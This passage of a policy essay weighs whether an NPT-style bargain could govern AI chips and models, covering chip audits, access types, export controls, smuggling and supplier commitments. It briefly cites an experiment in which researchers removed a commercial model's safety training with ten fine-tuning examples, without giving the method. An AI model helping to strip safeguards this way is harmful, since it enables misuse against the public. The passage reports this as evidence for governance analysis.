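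One condition is that inspectors can verify peaceful use. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and so learn something about what the owner could do with it. An inspector learns much less from counting chips, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or help design a weapon. Belfield describes a partial solution, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If such a run used a tenth of a site's chips, an auditor who challenged 30 of the site's chips would have about a 96% chance of reaching at least one used in the run (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor would learn that the chip was busy but not what it was computing, and the method works only if the auditor has a complete list of the chips.

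Defenders can reply that the agency would need to verify only the scale of the work. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. Nuclear inspectors don't verify intentions either. But small operations can also do harm. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Inspections could therefore support a promise not to train the largest models in secret, but not a general promise to use AI peacefully. Even the narrower promise would be hard to verify if developers learned to train such models across many small, scattered sites, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would then be much less compelling.

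Access to AI may itself spread the danger, as some civil nuclear help can. Like nuclear suppliers, AI suppliers can choose which kinds of access to offer. Access to a model over the internet is like reactor fuel, because the supplier can monitor and stop it. Published weights are more like training in nuclear science, because the supplier can't take either back. Chips fall in between, because the owner can use them for anything but will soon want newer ones.

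Most sharing proposals involve little computing power compared with the frontier. If the largest training run in 2030 used 10 million H100-equivalents, the low end of Belfield's range, a shared cluster of 50,000 would have 0.5% of that power. This is a fair answer to the fear that such a cluster would create a rival superpower, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because abilities that need a huge cluster today will need a smaller one later. Gomes reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. Nuclear rules can use stable thresholds because the enrichment needed for a bomb has not changed since 1945. An AI bargain would need to keep revising its limits, and a recipient could see each revision as the supplier changing the terms.

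Gomes argues that refusing access has its own risks, because when countries have no approved route to AI, demand moves to smugglers, providers beyond Western regulation and models that people run unsupervised. He cites an American case against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The case shows that evasion happens, but not that more legal access would reduce it. Some smugglers' customers are in countries that no supplier would approve under any bargain.

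Having fewer rival suppliers seems to make AI chips easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By Gheorghe's logic, so few sellers should find it easy to hold back supply. AI models are harder to control, because Chinese companies publish capable ones that any country can download.

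A near-monopoly also gives the supplier little reason to offer a bargain. Eisenhower proposed to share nuclear technology after the American monopoly had ended, and the NPT needed Soviet agreement. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. They contrast the treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. If they are right, Chinese competition in chips would weaken American export controls but could make a joint agreement more likely. The two governments might instead compete for customers by offering easier terms, as nuclear sellers did before 1974.

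The last condition is that suppliers are willing to bind themselves. The NPT's suppliers accepted only a loose duty to facilitate exchange, but they put it in a treaty. The United States has made no comparable commitment on chips, and buyers have little reason to expect one given its record since 2025. Signing one would take away a good deal of a president's freedom to change policy, such as by threatening a new tax within a week of a new licensing rule.

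Supporters of a bargain have two answers. Belfield says that building these institutions may take years or decades but can proceed in small steps, starting from national laws and existing export controls. A registry of chips, for instance, would be useful before anyone agreed on who deserved access. The second answer is commercial. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the tiers had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for the AI they wanted. American companies would sell more if buyers trusted future supply, and American officials need foreign customs services to find diverted chips. Both are reasons for Washington to make promises that would hurt its own interests to break, though so far it has made its firmest promises to countries that could pay for them.
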